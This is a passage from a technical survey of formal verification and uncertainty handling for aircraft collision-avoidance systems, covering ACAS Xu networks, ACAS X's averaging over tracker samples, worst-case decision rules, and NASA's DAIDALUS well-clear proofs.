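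The flight rule has a drawback that did not appear in the VerticalCAS result, because the intruder there held a constant altitude. Two noisy estimates can use up the one permitted reversal. If the intruder then turns towards the ownship, the system can no longer change direction. A narrower rule would block a reversal only while the uncertainty set contains positions that call for opposite directions. This is in effect a membership check whose fallback is to keep turning the same way, and the system could still reverse once the intruder is clearly on one side.

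The penalty separates the border for switching from a left advisory to a right one from the border for switching back. The network should switch to right only when the intruder is well to one side, and back to left only when it is well to the other. Measurement error alone can't cause repeated switching at a fixed true position if the gap between these borders is more than twice the error bound. With a 5% error, the gap must be more than 500 ft at a range of 5,000 ft and more than 2,000 ft at 20,000 ft. This condition follows from the geometry and does not come from the 2019 paper. Analysing whole cells requires a slightly wider gap, by the width of a cell.

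### Local robustness as a sensor tolerance

One way to avoid repeating the closed-loop analysis is to show that the error never changes the advisory. Irfan and colleagues use the standard definition. A network N is δ-locally robust at an input x if

*N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ.*

Suppose that the network is δ-locally robust at the estimate x̂ and that the measurement error is at most δ. The true state then lies within δ of x̂, so the aircraft gets the same advisory that perfect sensors would have given it. A system can check this robustness in flight because it knows the estimate. If both conditions held at every second, the aircraft would follow a path that a proof for exact sensing already covers. Because the inputs mix feet with degrees, it makes sense to divide each one by its own error bound first, so that a radius of 1 represents the full allowed error.

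The condition fails near every border between advisories, because the true state could be on the other side. Better training can move the borders but can't remove them. The border between left and right matters most, because a head-on intruder is close to it.

Irfan and colleagues tested robustness away from the borders. They grouped neighbouring table points with the same advisory into boxes, sampled 36,375 boxes across 45 networks, and used a verifier to measure how much of each box kept that advisory. They halved failing boxes along their widest sides until each side was down to 5% of the input's full range. The median network was robust in 99.66% of the volume and the worst in 67.03%.

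By construction, the boxes leave out the space between neighbouring table points with different advisories, so these percentages are not the share of encounters in which a sensor error is harmless. The table has 41 values for the bearing, about 9° apart, so the omitted strip is about 9° wide. A 5% position error adds 2.9° on each side, where the estimate could lie in a box and the true state outside it. These robustness results therefore provide no tolerance for the error in a strip of roughly 15° at each such border.

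A network also doesn't have to be robust everywhere to be safe. The ACAS sXu networks had non-robust regions, but the closed-loop analysis still proved 1,000 ft of separation, compared with 781 ft for the original table. Like the first HorizontalCAS proof, this one assumed exact measurements, fixed speeds and an intruder that flies straight. With a turn-rate tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second, the proved separation fell to 475 ft, just under the requirement.

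### Smaller cells near the borders

Most of the difficulty lies near the borders between advisories, so uniform cells waste computation elsewhere. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, start with one cell that covers the whole input space and split it wherever the network can give more than one advisory, down to a minimum size. Before calling the verifier, they run the network at the corners of the cell. If the advisories at the corners differ, the program splits the cell without calling the verifier, and only along the dimensions in which the advisories differ. On VerticalCAS this took 656 seconds, against an estimated 16,000 for uniform cells of the minimum size.

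The researchers also computed an upper bound on the probability of a near midair collision, rather than a yes-or-no answer. They gave the aircraft random accelerations, including a 20% chance that the ownship moves against its advisory. In a simplified version in which the intruder descends at a fixed rate, splitting at the borders alone left the bound at 1, which guarantees nothing. Further splitting where the outcome depended heavily on the next cell lowered the bound to 0.0305, and also splitting where the outcome depended heavily on the advisory lowered it to 0.0268. For the full system, the bound was 0.0605 for encounters starting 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation.

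The analysis contains no sensor error. If a designer added it by enlarging the cells, the program would keep splitting cells near each border down to the minimum size. It should stop where the uncertainty set itself crosses the border, because splitting can't help there. The probabilities alone wouldn't fix the problem of alternating errors, because the method still assumes the worst advisory available in each cell. The method would need a model of how likely the errors are, including how each error depends on the previous one.

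### Collisions with perfect sensors

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that the original ACAS Xu networks can allow collisions even with no sensor noise, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They usually found these collisions in less than a minute of computing.

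Bak and Tran search backwards from the collision states. They compute which states could have led there one second earlier and keep those in which the network would have given the required advisory. To make the search finite, they round the positions, speeds and headings given to the network. When the search reached a legitimate starting point, they replayed the encounter without rounding and confirmed the collision in the original system. This replay avoids the ambiguity of a failed reachability proof.

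Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. In one, the ownship was moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. The rounded system was provably safe when the ownship's speed was restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. It was also proved safe at the two HorizontalCAS speeds, in 61 seconds. The 1,046 ft result is compatible with the collisions because the collisions occur at speeds that the HorizontalCAS proof does not cover.

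If an encounter ends in a collision with exact measurements, a correct analysis with enlarged cells cannot prove it safe, because any bound on the position error includes zero error. Verifying the system with exact sensing first takes comparatively little computation and can save a lot of wasted work.

Enlarging a cell can miss possible inputs when an angle wraps around. In one collision, the advisory jumped from weak left to strong right seconds before impact, as the bearing passed from −180° to 180°. Both values mean directly behind the ownship, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. If the true bearing is 179° and the error is 2°, the network may receive −179°. A cell simply extended to 181° includes values above 180°, which never occur, and misses those between −180° and −179°. HorizontalCAS avoids this problem for position by using x and y inputs, but its relative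 heading input still wraps around.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *ACAS Xu Benchmarks*, turned the closed-loop problem into a public set of test cases. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, use another set of ten cases to prove safety from uncertain starting positions, for example anywhere within 5,000 ft along one axis and 200 ft along the other. The networks receive the actual state throughout, so these ranges cover many possible encounters and are not a tolerance for sensor error.

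### The smallest error that causes a collision

Krish, Mata and colleagues added measurement error to a search of this kind in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (2024). In their model the aircraft moves from its true state x, while the network receives x + δ, with a new error δ every second. The program starts from a collision and builds a tree of possible earlier states. A verifier finds the smallest error that would produce each advisory, and the program always extends the branch that needs the smallest error. The first branch to reach a safe starting state gives the smallest error that can lead to that collision.

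For the original ACAS Xu networks at fixed speeds, the smallest error found to cause a collision was 0.63% of each input's full range, or 385 ft in distance and about 2.3° in both bearing and relative heading. (The article prints the angles as 0.04°, but the value matches radians.) The researchers proved the minimum for each collision state they tried, but they only sampled these states, so a smaller error might cause a collision they did not examine.

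Errors in angle led to collisions far more readily than errors in distance. With only the bearing uncertain, an error of 5.0° was enough to cause a collision, and with only the relative heading uncertain, 8.1° was enough. With only the range uncertain, no collision was found for errors up to 10% of its full scale, or about 6,000 ft. Most of the collision paths required an error in more than three quarters of the steps, and none resulted from a single bad reading, so for this controller a lasting bias in bearing deserves more attention than an occasional bad reading.

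In these results, when range and bearing could both be wrong and the heading was exact, the smallest error that caused a collision was about 780 ft in range and 4.6° in bearing. A 5% position error is smaller than both figures at any range below about 15,600 ft. This hints that the HorizontalCAS proof failed more because of the approximations than because of a real danger. It is only a hint, because the networks and speeds differ and the collision states were a sample.

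### Closed-loop work in 2025 and 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) again included the original networks among its benchmarks. The competition tests properties of a single network output, not of a whole flight.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a verifier for whole trajectories that allows a bounded disturbance at every step. Its quick method computes a separate interval for each quantity after each step, which loses the relationships between quantities, much as using whole cells does. Its tighter method preserves these relationships by expressing later states in terms of the starting state and all the disturbances so far. A designer could represent sensor error by adding the disturbance to the network's input. If the disturbances are independent, however, the error could change sign every second unless the designer also set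 an explicit limit on how fast it can change.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies a technique from optimal control to controllers that receive uncertain states. *GUARDIAN* (2026) computes bounds on a neural network's state estimate while the system runs and passes them to a safety filter that can override the controller. The margin for error can then vary with the current uncertainty, whereas the HorizontalCAS test had to assume 5% everywhere.

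## Choosing an advisory from several possible states: ACAS X and worst-case alternatives

Every network discussed so far receives a single estimate x̂, and TCAS also works from single estimates. In the operational ACAS X, the tracker passes on several possible states, each with a weight, and the system picks the advisory that does best on average over them. This keeps information about measurement error that a single estimate discards. It also changes what a cell-by-cell proof can show about the system, because the advisory no longer depends on one input.

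### Averaging over the tracker's samples

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the cycle that ACAS X repeats every second. The system combines new sensor readings with models of the sensors and of aircraft motion to update its belief state, a probability distribution over the true state. It then looks up the cost of each advisory at weighted samples from that distribution. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) explains that the samples draw closer together as the tracker becomes more certain. ACAS X is now an accepted international standard, and a recent review, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), still describes it as using these weighted samples.

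Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer developed the method at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They published it in 2011 in a journal article, *Accounting for State Uncertainty in Collision Avoidance*, and the same year's technical report by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, gives the details and a set of experiments. If the samples are s₁, s₂ and so on, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and J(s, a) is the table's expected cost for advisory *a* in state *s*, the rule is:

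*Choose the advisory a with the smallest Σ wᵢ J(sᵢ, a).*

If a safe state is slightly more likely than a dangerous one, averaging still gives the dangerous state nearly half the weight, whereas looking up only the most likely state would leave it out.

The 2011 report simulates a sensor that has errors with a standard deviation of 50 ft in range and 10° in bearing, and that rounds altitude to 25 ft increments. An unscented Kalman filter, a standard tracking algorithm, converts the readings into a bell-shaped distribution over the intruder's relative horizontal position and velocity. The filter represents this distribution by a few points placed symmetrically around the best estimate. For the intruder's altitude and vertical rate, the designers kept only the most probable values, because they expected little uncertainty there and wanted to save computing time.

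The true state can lie outside all of these samples, so they are not an uncertainty set. A common version of the filter places the outer points about 1.7 standard deviations from the estimate, and a normally distributed error in one dimension exceeds that about 8% of the time. The sensor model also leaves out biases, although Katz and colleagues say that bearing errors are correlated over time. A lasting bearing error moves every sample in the same direction. The filter treats each reading's error as independent, so its estimated uncertainty shrinks around a wrong position.

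### Uncertainty that ends after one second

The table is calculated as if the system always knows the exact state. J(s, a) is the cost of issuing *a* now, plus the expected cost of choosing optimally, with perfect knowledge, from the next second on. The average therefore accounts for the present uncertainty but assumes that it will be gone one second later. This approximation, called QMDP, tends to fail where some actions would reveal the state, because it assigns no value to that information. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expect it to do little harm in collision avoidance, since the choice of advisory hardly affects how accurately the sensors locate the intruder.

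The formula can also underestimate the risk of waiting. Suppose the intruder may be slightly to the left or slightly to the right. Waiting a second has a low penalty in either state, because the table is computed on the assumption that the system will then have the exact state and turn the correct way. If the sensor data still doesn't distinguish left from right a second later, the same calculation favours waiting again. This continues until waiting has a high penalty even with exact state information, and by then a system without that information may have too little time.

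Other methods drop the assumption. Wolf and Kochenderfer (2011), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Using Monte Carlo Real-Time Belief Space Search*, search over the system's possible future beliefs. Bai, Hsu and colleagues (2011), in *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*, include the uncertainty in the decision problem they solve, and report up to 70 times less collision risk than earlier models. The earlier models were two-dimensional and the new ones are three-dimensional, so the figure does not measure how much the averaging shortcut alone raises the risk.

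### Simulations with a noisy sensor

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared TCAS with two versions of their optimized system, which differ in how they estimate the time until the aircraft meet horizontally. One uses a model of horizontal motion that depends on bearing, and the other uses only the range and its rate of change, much as TCAS does. A near midair collision here means that the aircraft are separated by less than 500 ft horizontally and less than 100 ft vertically.

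| Encounters | System | Near midair collisions per million, exact sensor | Same, noisy sensor | Encounters with an alert, exact sensor | Same, noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Optimized, uses bearing | 61 | 70 | 12% | 20% |
| Realistic | Optimized, range only | 37 | 34 | 40% | 39% |
| Realistic | TCAS | 154 | 143 | 47% | 50% |
| Random accelerations | Optimized, uses bearing | 1 | 29 | 72% | 75% |
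| Random accelerations | Optimized, range only | 1 | 8 | 99% | 90% |
| Random accelerations | TCAS | 61 | 75 | 99% | 99% |

In realistic encounters, noise mostly causes extra alerts in the version that uses bearing. In random encounters, many of which are head-on, noise raises that version's collisions from 1 to 29 per million. When the researchers varied the bearing error separately, they found that collisions increase because a very noisy bearing makes the system misjudge the intruder's heading and sometimes fail to alert. TCAS is less sensitive to bearing error because it uses bearing only to suppress alerts when the aircraft will clearly miss each other.

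The optimized system was safer than TCAS in every comparison, but this is little evidence for the benefit of averaging, because the two systems differ in their whole logic as well as in how they treat uncertainty. The same limitation applies to the result Holland and colleagues had by 2013, when they measured 59% less collision risk than with TCAS after further tuning. To isolate the benefit of averaging, one would run the same table once with all the samples and once with only the best estimate.

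### Which proofs survive averaging

The proofs in the earlier sections concern the advisory at a single input. The derivation below, which is not from the ACAS X literature, shows what they imply when the system averages over samples. It uses scores, where higher is better, instead of costs, and Q(x, a) is the score of advisory *a* at state *x*.

Suppose a verifier has proved that advisory A scores best everywhere in a region, and that all the samples lie in this region. Then Q(xᵢ, A) > Q(xᵢ, a) for every sample and every other advisory *a*. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

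*Σ wᵢ Q(xᵢ, A) > Σ wᵢ Q(xᵢ, a),*

so A also wins the average. The property "always advises A here" survives, whatever the weights are.

"Never advises B here" does not survive. Take two equally weighted samples, one with the intruder slightly to the right and one with it slightly to the left:

| Advisory | Score at sample 1 | Score at sample 2 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
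| Strong right | −10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Clear of conflict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Clear of conflict has the best average score, though it isn't the best advisory at either sample. A verifier could prove that the network never advises clear of conflict in the region, and the averaging system would still advise it.

This affects two of the ten properties that the 2017 *Reluplex* study posed for the ACAS Xu networks. They prohibit a clear-of-conflict advisory when the intruder is directly ahead and either approaching or moving away more slowly than the ownship. With the intruder directly ahead, a small bearing error puts some samples on the left and others on the right.

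Averaging can also violate the hybrid controller's Property 1, which permits any advisory found at a corner of the box. If a box allows only strong left and strong right, an average over samples in that box can produce clear of conflict. Property 1 is guaranteed to hold for the average only if all the samples lie in boxes that allow the same single advisory.

A stronger version of "never advises B" still holds after averaging. If one particular advisory A scores higher than B throughout the region, then A also scores higher on average, so B cannot be chosen. In the example, strong left scores higher than clear of conflict at one sample and strong right does at the other, but neither does at both. A verifier can check the stronger property by searching the region for a point where B scores at least as high as A. In general, a property still holds after averaging if the lists of scores that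 satisfy it form a convex set, meaning that any average of those lists also satisfies it.

If the proof includes a margin, it may be enough for only some of the samples to lie in the region. Suppose A beats every other advisory by at least *m* inside the region and trails by at most *M* outside it, and the samples inside have total weight *p*. Then A wins whenever *pm* > (1 − *p*)*M*. With a margin of 2 inside and a deficit of up to 20 outside, more than about 91% of the weight must be inside.

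A network that replaces the table must also be more accurate when scores are averaged, because their sizes now matter. If a network gives strong left a score of 30 instead of 10 at sample 1, it still picks the table's advisory at both samples. But strong left's average rises to 10, so the network now chooses strong left after averaging, while the table chooses clear of conflict. The network is guaranteed to make the same choice as the table if every network score is within *e* of the table's and the table's chosen advisory leads on average by more than 2*e*. In the example the lead is 1, so this guarantee requires every network score to be within less than 0.5 of the table's.

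Even when "always advises A" survives, the designer still needs an error bound to show that A suits the true state.

### Choosing the best worst case

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) replaces the average with a minimum, which removes the need for probabilities. Its rule computes a lower bound on each action's score over an error box around the estimate, then picks the action with the highest bound.

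Computing the exact minimum is too slow for use in motion, so the method approximates the network:

1. Start with the interval x̂ᵢ ± εᵢ for each input, where εᵢ is the error bound for that input.
2. Compute an interval [*l*, *u*] for the value *z* that enters each neuron. The neuron outputs *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise.
3. If the interval contains only positive or only negative values, the neuron's behaviour is a straight line and needs no approximation. If it contains both, enclose the output between two parallel lines of slope *u*/(*u* − *l*).
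4. Combine the lines into one linear function for each action, *c* + Σ gᵢxᵢ, that never exceeds the action's score anywhere in the box. Its minimum over the box is *c* + Σ gᵢx̂ᵢ − Σ εᵢ|gᵢ|.

The approximation is conservative but becomes looser as the box grows. For a neuron whose input lies between −1 and 3, the slope is 0.75, so the lower line gives −0.75 at an input of −1, where the real output is 0.

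If the true state is in the box, the network's score for the chosen action there is at least the computed bound. The journal version, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), adds a certificate that limits how much the choice can lose. In the true state, the best action's score can exceed the chosen action's score by at most the highest upper bound of any action minus the chosen action's lower bound. Both results concern the network's scores, which the researchers assume training has made correct. If the scores may be off by α, the certificate has to grow by 2α.

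### The cost in the pedestrian experiment

In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The robot moved at 1 m/s and chose among 11 changes of heading, up to 30° to either side. The researchers trained a small network with exact positions, then added errors to the other agent's measured position. Some errors were random, and others came from an attack designed to make the robot choose badly. Each data point covers 500 runs.

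Larger boxes led to fewer collisions. In one encounter with random errors of up to 0.4 m, the ordinary network hit the other agent, while the worst-case rule with a box of ±0.1 m avoided it and reached the goal. When there was no error, a small box reduced the reward only slightly. But the reward fell sharply once the box exceeded about ±0.1 m in the 2019 results and ±0.2 m in the 2020 results. At ±2 m, the robot moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

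The box that performed well against 0.4 m errors was thus too small for the guarantee to apply. A box of ±0.4 m would have restored the guarantee, but performance had already collapsed at that size. Although the experiment gives good evidence that considering nearby states prevents collisions, the guarantee did not cover the successful runs with large random errors.

Everett and colleagues partly blame the collapse on states unlike any in the training data, where the network's scores are unreliable. Loose bounds also contribute when the boxes are large, but for boxes below ±0.1 m, a slower method with tighter bounds gave the same action more than 99% of the time. In Pong, they computed the worst case exactly by trying every possible ball position, and the game score still fell when the assumed error was larger than the real one.

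The rewards also explain some of the running away. Reaching the goal earned 1, a collision earned −0.25, and never arriving earned 0. If heading for the goal carries any risk of collision, its worst case is −0.25, so the worst-case rule selects a course that avoids both the collision and the goal. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, an averaging rule compares 1 − 1.25*p* with 0, where *p* is the probability of a collision. It therefore selects the goal unless *p* exceeds 80%. Neither choice would be acceptable for an aircraft, so the designer has to choose the collision penalty to suit the decision rule.

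Computing time was not a problem. A decision with bounds took 1.85 milliseconds on a desktop processor, compared with 0.30 without them.

### The two rules on the same samples

In the two-sample example, both rules choose clear of conflict. It has the best average, 1 against 0, and the best worst case, 1 against −10. The certificate for the worst-case choice is 10 − 1 = 9, which is exactly what the aircraft loses compared with the correct turn, whichever sample is true. (A real error box would also include the states between the samples, where clear of conflict might score lower.)

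Changing the weights can make the two rules choose different advisories. If sample 1 has a weight of 90%, strong left has the best average, 8, but the worst-case rule still chooses clear of conflict. The averaging rule switches to strong left at a weight of 55%, so fairly weak evidence about which side the intruder is on can change its choice. It does well over many encounters if the weights are right. Under the worst-case rule, such evidence has no effect until it is strong enough to shrink the box, but a wrong weight has no effect either.

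Both rules use scores that assume the state is known exactly from the next step on, so neither fixes the problem with waiting. If "clear of conflict" scores 1 only on the assumption that the aircraft can turn the correct way a second later, both rules overrate it.

The worst-case rule also does not preserve "never advises B", as the same table shows. It does preserve "always advises A" if the minimums are exact, because every other advisory scores lower than A at the state where A scores lowest. With approximate bounds, it may not. Suppose A scores higher than B at every state in the box, with a true minimum of 5 for A and 4 for B, but the computed bounds are 2 for A and 3 for B. The rule then chooses B. A designer can prevent this by issuing A directly whenever an existing proof of "always advises A" covers the whole box.

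*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, the 2026 work on sets of probability distributions, falls between the two rules because it uses probabilities but doesn't rely on any single set of weights. A simpler combination would first apply a shield to the uncertainty set and then average the scores of the remaining advisories. The error bound would determine which advisories are allowed, and the weights would only rank them. In the example, if clear of conflict is unacceptable at both samples and each turn is unacceptable at one, the shield removes every advisory.

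## NASA's detect-and-avoid software: a check proved conservative for the true state

The weighted samples in ACAS X can all miss the true state, so they support good average performance but no proof about the aircraft's actual encounter. DAIDALUS, a software library from NASA's Langley Research Center, comes with such proofs. Its core is a region test much like a membership check, which makes it relevant here even though nothing in it is learned. The test receives reported positions and velocities, and machine-checked theorems relate its answer to the actual positions and velocities.

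The remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft has to stay "well clear" of other traffic without being able to look out of a window. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, defines this phrase exactly in its standard DO-365, and NASA's DAIDALUS software is the reference implementation. DAIDALUS alerts the pilot when two aircraft are about to come too close, and displays the headings, speeds and altitudes that would lead to a violation.

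### The well-clear region

Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS* (2018), set out the definition. Two aircraft violate it when they are too close both vertically and horizontally. With the default settings, too close vertically means within 450 ft. For the horizontal part, let s be the position of one aircraft relative to the other, v their relative velocity and D a distance of 4,000 ft. The aircraft are too close if ‖s‖ ≤ D. They are also too close if they are on course to pass within D of each other and τ is at most 35 seconds, where

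*τ = (D² − ‖s‖²) / (s · v).*

τ is a stand-in for the time remaining, and the logic comes from TCAS. For two aircraft meeting head-on at a combined 400 ft/s, the violation begins at a range of about 15,060 ft.

For intruders without a working transponder, a later revision of the standard uses a simple cylinder with a radius of 2,200 ft that extends 450 ft above and below the aircraft. The examples and most of the experiments below use this cylinder.

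Here the acceptable states are those outside the region, so a false acceptance is a missed violation and a false rejection is a needless alert.

### From covariances to error bounds

A tracker that follows an aircraft usually reports how uncertain its estimates are, in the form of variances and covariances. Version 2 of DAIDALUS can turn these into four error bounds, for horizontal position, horizontal velocity, altitude and vertical speed:

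1. For each aircraft, form the covariance matrix of the horizontal position error. It describes an ellipse around the reported position.
2. Take the larger eigenvalue of the matrix. Its square root is the standard deviation along the ellipse's longest axis.
3. Multiply this by a chosen number of standard deviations.
4. Do the same for horizontal velocity. For altitude and vertical speed, which have one dimension each, multiply the standard deviation directly.
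5. Add the ownship's bound to the intruder's.

Suppose the intruder's position has a standard deviation of 300 ft both east-west and north-south, with a correlation of 0.8. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 162,000 and 18,000 ft², so the standard deviation is 402 ft along the longest axis and 134 ft along the shortest. These axes are diagonal, so using the 300 ft figures would understate the largest error. With a multiplier of 2, the intruder contributes 805 ft. If the ownship contributes 100 ft, the bound is 905 ft.

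The method is conservative in two ways. It replaces the ellipse with a circle that encloses it, which in this example has three times the area. It also adds the two aircraft's errors as if both could reach their limits in the worst directions at once. If the errors are independent and equally large, this sum is 41% larger than the usual combined error, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

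The direction of the error, which the circle discards, can be useful. In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) consider a drone whose cameras measure the direction to an intruder well but the distance poorly, so the errors lie mostly along the line of sight. They reason that the intruder will therefore pass close to a plane defined by the two aircraft's velocities, and they steer the drone perpendicular to this plane. In simulation, this worked substantially better than steering away from the single predicted position. Unlike DAIDALUS, the method has no proof about the true state.

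### A multiplier that shrinks with distance

A velocity error matters more the further ahead the software predicts. If the position error is at most *e* and the velocity error is at most *w*, the true relative position *t* seconds from now can be up to *e* + *tw* from the predicted one. With bounds of 500 ft and 10 ft/s, the prediction can be off by up to 900 ft after 40 seconds.

DAIDALUS therefore allows a smaller velocity multiplier at long range, to avoid constant alerts from distant traffic. The multiplier is supposed to rise steadily as the aircraft approach each other from a set distance. However, the formula printed in the article by Narkawicz and colleagues applies the sliding value beyond that distance and a constant within it. With multipliers of 2.0 and 0.4 and a distance of 3 nautical miles, the printed formula gives −1.2 at 6 miles, but an error bound can't be negative. The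 two conditions are evidently swapped. Wu and Lee, in *Impact of Airborne Radar Uncertainties on Detect-and-Avoid Systems' Performance* (2020), ran the software with a multiplier that falls linearly from 2.0 at zero range to 0.4 at 3 miles, as the article's explanation requires.

The reduction can determine whether the pilot gets an alert. Suppose an intruder is 12,000 ft ahead and 3,000 ft to the side, closing at 300 ft/s, so that it should pass at 3,000 ft in 40 seconds. The position bound is 500 ft and the velocity error has a standard deviation of 5 ft/s. A constant multiplier of 2 gives the 900 ft total from above, so the aircraft might pass at 2,100 ft, inside the 2,200 ft cylinder, and the software alerts. The sliding multiplier is about 0.91 at this range, which reduces the total to 683 ft. The software does not alert, because the closest pass it calculates is then 2,317 ft.

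### The theorem

Write ŝ and v̂ for the reported relative position and velocity and s and v for the actual ones, with a subscript z for the vertical components. The theorem has two hypotheses. The first is that every error is within its bound:

*‖s − ŝ‖ ≤ e_s, ‖v − v̂‖ ≤ e_v, |s_z − ŝ_z| ≤ e_sz, |v_z − v̂_z| ≤ e_vz.*

The second assumption is that both aircraft fly straight at constant velocity during the period in question. Under these assumptions, if the actual states violate well clear, the software reports a violation from the reported states.

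Narkawicz and colleagues proved this for three functions. The first tests a single future moment, the second computes the interval in which a violation is possible, and the third returns yes or no for a whole period. They used PVS, a program that checks each step of a proof. The theorem implies that if its hypotheses hold and the software reports no violation, there is none. A membership check must meet this condition to rule out false acceptances, and here the condition covers the future path as well as the present state.

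The theorem does not limit false rejections. A program that always reported a violation would also satisfy it, so only experiments can establish whether the check is useful.

A designer could use the same construction for a learned controller, with a separate region for each advisory. For the ACAS Xu networks, the designer would first have to convert the bounds from feet to the networks' own inputs. A position error of 400 ft changes the range by at most 400 ft, but it can change the bearing by up to 4.6° at 5,000 ft and 23.6° at 1,000 ft. A velocity error of 15 ft/s for an intruder flying at 185 ft/s can change its heading by up to about 4.7°. A fixed tolerance in degrees would therefore be too large at long range or too small at short range.

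### Turning aircraft and translated code

The second hypothesis fails when an aircraft turns. An intruder flying at 250 ft/s and turning at one degree per second ends up about 1,900 ft from its straight-line path after 30 seconds, which is most of the cylinder's radius. Callari and colleagues point out that low-altitude traffic such as patrol helicopters and paramotors turns more often than aircraft at cruising height, so the hypothesis is least reliable where many drones will fly. DAIDALUS compensates by repeating the check with each new set of measurements, but each check still assumes straight flight from then on.

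The proofs also cover only the algorithms as written in PVS. Aircraft would run Java or C++ versions that the developers translated by hand. In 2018 the developers planned to run the PVS and translated versions on the same test cases and compare the outputs, as they had for earlier releases. These tests can expose translation errors but can't prove there are none.

Descriptions of the software differ on how it applies the bounds. In *Applying Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation Schemes to Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (2020), Abramson, Refai and colleagues say it creates "phantom" intruders around the sensed one and combines the results for all of them. Narkawicz and colleagues instead describe formulas that take the four bounds as inputs. A finite set of phantoms could all stay clear while a state between them does not, so testing phantoms supports the theorem only together with an argument that covers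 the states in between.

Wu and Lee's simulation, following DO-365, filters alerts before showing them to the pilot. It displays an alert only after at least two of four consecutive checks have returned one, and then keeps it on for at least four seconds. The filter suppresses flickering, but it can also delay the pilot's warning of a violation that the check reports. The theorem applies to the individual check, not to the filtered alert.

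### How often the errors stay within the bounds

The theorem takes the four bounds as given. How often real errors stay within them depends on the multiplier, on the shape of the error distribution and on whether the tracker's covariances are right. For a Gaussian error of equal size in all horizontal directions, a circle of *k* standard deviations contains a share of 1 − e^(−k²/2). This is less than the familiar figures for a single dimension:

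| Standard deviations | Two-dimensional error | Error along a single line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.7% | 31.1% |
| 1 | 39.3% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 99.7% |

Coverage for an elongated ellipse falls between the two columns, because DAIDALUS draws its circle around the longest axis. Adding the two aircraft's bounds also raises coverage. If both aircraft have equal and independent errors, bounds of two standard deviations each give 98.2% coverage of the relative error. If a radar measures the intruder's position far less accurately than the ownship knows its own, the intruder's error dominates and coverage stays close to the values in the table.

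All four bounds have to hold at once. Wu and Lee used multipliers of 2.0 for horizontal position and 1.0 for altitude and vertical speed, along with the sliding velocity multiplier. If the errors are independent, equal in all horizontal directions and mostly the intruder's, they all stay within these bounds about 35% of the time at very short range and only about 3% of the time at 3 miles. These percentages come from the Gaussian formula, not from measurements.

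The theorem guarantees nothing when an error falls outside its bound, but the software can still detect violations in those cases. The error may point in a harmless direction, and most violations would show up even without a margin. The 97% figure is therefore not the share of distant violations that the software misses.

According to NASA's documentation, DAIDALUS neither filters nor combines sensor data and keeps no memory of earlier aircraft states, so the surrounding system has to do the filtering and tracking and supply the covariances. If a tracker reports half the true standard deviation, a nominal multiplier of 2 is really 1, and the coverage drops from 86.5% to 39.3%. An unmodeled constant bias has a similar effect. The theorem still holds in both cases, but its hypothesis is false more often.

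### Bounds without the Gaussian assumption

Narkawicz and colleagues also built an alternative that works for any error distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which limits how likely a quantity is to lie more than *k* standard deviations to one side of its mean:

*P(X − μ ≥ kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²).*

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable probability *p* and solving for *k* gives the multiplier

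*k = √(1/p − 1).*

For a limit on errors in both directions, the probability doubles to 2*p*. The software calculates means and variances for the quantities in the well-clear definition, such as the distance at closest approach, and uses the multiplier to check whether the probability of a violation may exceed a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts, although one passage in the article states the reverse.

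The multipliers are much larger than those for a Gaussian error:

| Acceptable probability, one side | Gaussian | Cantelli | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 4.36 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 9.95 | 4.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 31.6 | 10.2 |

Suppose the distance at closest approach has a standard deviation of 500 ft. To keep the probability of passing within 2,200 ft below 1%, the mean distance must be at least about 3,360 ft if the distribution is Gaussian, or about 7,180 ft using Cantelli's inequality. A check based on Cantelli's inequality would therefore alert for every pass with a mean distance between these values, even though a Gaussian check would not.

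Cantelli's inequality has to be this loose because one distribution reaches its limit exactly. Take a sensor with a standard deviation of 100 ft that reads about 10 ft too low 99% of the time and 995 ft too high the other 1%. Its average error is zero, but one reading in a hundred is off by 9.95 standard deviations. A designer who knows only the mean and standard deviation can't rule this sensor out. Knowing more about the error, such as that its distribution has a single peak, would allow a smaller multiplier. At a probability of one in ten million, which is closer to the certified tail risks in aviation, the Cantelli multiplier is 3,162 and the Gaussian one is 5.2.

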